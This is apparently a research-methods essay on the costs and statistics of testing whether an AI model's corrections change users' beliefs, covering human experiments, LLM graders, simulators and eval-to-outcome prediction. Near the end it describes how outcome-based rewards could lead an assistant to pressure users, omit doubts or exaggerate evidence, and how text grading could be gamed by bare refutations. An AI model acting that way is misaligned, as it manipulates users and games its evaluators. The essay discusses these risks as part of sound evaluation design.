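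According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers should pay participants at least $12 an hour. Prolific adds a fee of 42.857% for companies and about 33.3% for universities and non-profits. At that minimum, a 15-minute session costs a company $4.29 per person, and two groups of 251 people cost about $2,150. At the $18 an hour that *Pushback in a Haystack* paid, the total would be about $3,230.

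Changing platform makes little difference to cost. CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing* lists fees of 40% and 25% for Connect, which *Just the Facts* used. Older studies often used Mechanical Turk, but it closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* page.

Prolific also requires researchers to pay people who fail a custom screening, with a minimum of $0.14 for a screener of up to a minute. Asking people to describe a belief takes longer. If the screener takes three minutes and pays $0.60, the roughly 1,050 people who fail it add $900, including the fee, which brings the total cost of the comparison to about $3,050.

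A delayed follow-up costs about $3,600 without screening, if 670 people take part in the first session and 502 of them return for a five-minute survey that pays $1. If the researcher allows for the effect to halve, the cost rises to about $14,400. The table's costs for behavioural measures assume a 15-minute study in which participants make one choice. Product logs can record actions without payments to participants, but someone has to build the logging and obtain consent.

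The AI costs little to run. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. In the Baseline conversations of *Just the Facts*, the AI wrote about 1,226 words per conversation. At these prices, a three-round conversation of that length costs around 5 cents, or $25 for all 502 people.

Response grading costs around $50 if each of two versions writes 1,000 replies of about 1,000 tokens and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 grades them. It can cost much more if the assistant reasons at length before answering, because developers usually pay for that text too. The $13,000 bill in *Pushback in a Haystack* works out at up to 22 cents per reply. At that rate, the same comparison would cost about $450.

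Having Sonnet play 2,000 users who each read one reply and rate a statement costs about $8, and 2,000 three-round conversations cost roughly $130. Validating the simulator is the expensive part. Suppose the simulated effect must be within 3 points of the human one, and the team wants an 80% chance of confirming this if the two are truly equal. The human experiment then needs about 930 people per group, which costs $8,000. The simulator saves money only if it replaces at least four ordinary human comparisons.

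### A staged plan

Response grading is cheap enough to run on every model version. The prompts should stay the same across versions and include true statements, and the labels should record whether and how the assistant pushes back. If a new version has stopped correcting an error altogether, the team can fix that without recruiting participants.

A validated simulator is useful when there are many candidate wordings. Testing 30 wordings and a control on people would take 31 groups of 251 and cost about $33,000. If a simulator picks the best four, and the team adds two low-ranked wordings as a check, the human experiment needs seven groups and costs about $7,500. Validating the simulator adds $8,000, which brings the total to about $15,500, less than half the cost of testing every wording on people. A team with only two or three candidates should skip the simulator.

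A comparison is worth testing on people only if response grading can't settle it and the result could change a decision. If the old version writes "is false" and the new one writes "is an oversimplification", both pass a yes-or-no grader but may affect readers very differently. The team should decide before the experiment what difference would make it keep the old wording. The experiment also needs a control group, because comparing the two wordings only with each other can't show whether either works.

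An experiment needs a delayed follow-up only if there was a clear difference at first and users will need the information later, as the sunspot student will in the exam. The study has to be large enough to detect an effect that has partly faded. With little more than 100 people left per group after two months, Corbett and Tangen's study was too small to confirm the AI conversation's lead over the textbook passage.

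Following up only the experiment with the largest immediate effect can also distort the result. That effect is usually large partly by luck, so dividing the later effect by it will make retention look too low. The team can avoid this by repeating the immediate test with new participants and following up those participants instead.

With $5,000 a year, a team could grade a few versions and run two human comparisons. With about $25,000, it could grade 20 versions and run three human comparisons, plus one follow-up large enough to detect an effect that has halved.

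### Does a better text score mean a better result?

The plan assumes that response grading catches most of the changes that matter, and agreement between the judge and human labellers isn't enough to show this. Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, that a company needs to know whether *changes* in the eval score predict *changes* in the outcome it cares about.

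To check this for corrections, the team would list its past changes to the assistant. For each one, it would record the change in the text score and the change in the effect on people's beliefs, as measured in a randomised experiment. It would then test whether the change in score predicts the change in effect across the whole list.

Random error in both numbers makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If R² is the share of the variation in human results that the text score accounts for, then

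observed R² = true R² × reliability of the text score × reliability of the human result.

Reliability here means the share of the variation between measured changes that is real rather than noise. In Schultzberg's example, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 reduce a true R² of 0.6 to a measured 0.24. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the noise in each measurement and subtracting it.

A reliability of about 0.5 is realistic for belief experiments. With two groups of 251, the measured difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the true effects of different changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, only a little over half of the variance in the measured effects comes from differences between the true effects.

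Schultzberg turns the relationship into a rule for deciding which changes to test on people. The company releases a change without a human test if the text score rises enough that the chance of no improvement for users is below a set limit. It drops the change if the score falls far enough, and tests everything in between on people. In Schultzberg's main example, which assumes a fairly strong relationship (a true R² of 0.6) and a limit of 10%, the company would approve 14% of changes, reject 6% and still need to test the other 80% on people.

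The rule also needs a lot of past data. With a limit of 5%, the actual error rate exceeded the limit in 20% of simulated histories with 100 past changes and in 6% of those with 400. At $2,150 each, 100 human comparisons would cost $215,000, so this method is realistic only for companies that already run many experiments on their users.

Mixing two kinds of change can create a relationship that doesn't exist within either kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes where the score predicts nothing within each group, but combining the groups gives an R² of 0.81. This could happen if new models tended to improve both the text score and the effect on people, while changes in wording improved neither. A company that pooled the two kinds would wrongly trust the score to choose between wordings.

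A biased judge can even reverse the result. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the judge recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's. A real improvement of 2 percentage points then looks like a fall of 0.25 points, and grading more replies only makes the wrong estimate more precise. The judge in *Pushback in a Haystack* was less reliable on indirect pushback than on explicit refutation, so an assistant that switched to more tactful wording could get a similarly misleading score.

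Once a company relies on the rule, it stops collecting human results for the changes it approves or rejects automatically, so it won't notice if the relationship no longer holds. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of those changes to a human test.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correction for noise, the R² was 0.023, and under the rule all 183 changes went to a human test. Vague headlines can attract clicks, so a clarity score was perhaps unlikely to predict them. But the ratings were precise, which shows that a reliable score can still be nearly useless for predicting the outcome.

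### Why a handful of models is weak evidence

A cheaper option is to take several existing models and check whether those with better text scores also change people's beliefs more. If seven models showed a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect.

Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries have had the same difficulty. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) shows how to put confidence intervals on correlations between automatic scores and human judgements. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes such intervals as "rather wide". Scoring more summaries from each system narrows them, but can't make up for having few systems.

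One unusual model can also produce most of the correlation. Suppose six recent models all push back often, and a seventh, much older one almost never does. The old model will probably have both the worst text score and the smallest effect on beliefs, which could create a high correlation even if the score can't rank the other six correctly. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) discusses this problem and the alternative of counting how often the better system in a pair gets the better score.

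A team with only a few human experiments can do the same with pairs of versions. It should treat the result cautiously, because random scores would get at least eight out of ten pairs right about 5% of the time. It should also include pairs likely to expose the score's weaknesses, such as refutations with and without facts.

### Judging the reply or its result

There is a serious case for grading only the text. A developer controls what the assistant writes, but not whether anyone listens. If the assistant clearly tells a student that the sunspot cycle lasts about eleven years and explains why, and the student ignores it, the assistant has arguably done nothing wrong. The same reply could also persuade trusting readers and fail with suspicious ones, so a score based on readers' responses would partly measure how trusting they are.

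Judging an assistant by its results may also encourage it to pressure users. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, special training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%, but the gains came with lower accuracy. An assistant rewarded for changing minds could learn to leave out doubts, exaggerate the evidence or keep arguing after the user wants to move on, even when its correction is right.

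The argument about control is weaker than it looks, because the developer does control the assistant's replies. In a randomised comparison, both versions of the assistant face the same kinds of people, so a difference in results comes from the replies. One stubborn student is no reason to blame the assistant. Browser makers didn't control where people looked either, but they could change the design once studies showed that most people never noticed the padlock icon.

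The worry about pressure is harder to answer. Even if a team only measures belief change and doesn't train a model to produce it, always releasing the version that changes beliefs most still selects for persuasion, though more slowly than training would. Scoring the accuracy of people's beliefs on both true and false statements helps, but it doesn't rule out pressuring people into true beliefs.

The best design uses both kinds of test. Researchers can first use response grading to reject any version that invents evidence, overstates its certainty or keeps pressing the user, however effective it is. They can then use human experiments to choose among the versions that pass. The grader will miss some forms of pressure, so researchers should also ask participants whether they felt pressured and whether they can explain the right answer in their own words.

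Grading only the text still leaves bad incentives. An assistant rewarded for explicit refutation could learn to repeat that a claim is false without giving a reason, or to object to true claims.

How much evidence a company needs also depends on what it wants to claim. Response grading is enough to support the claim that an assistant points out errors. To claim that the assistant corrects people's misconceptions, the company has to test it with people.
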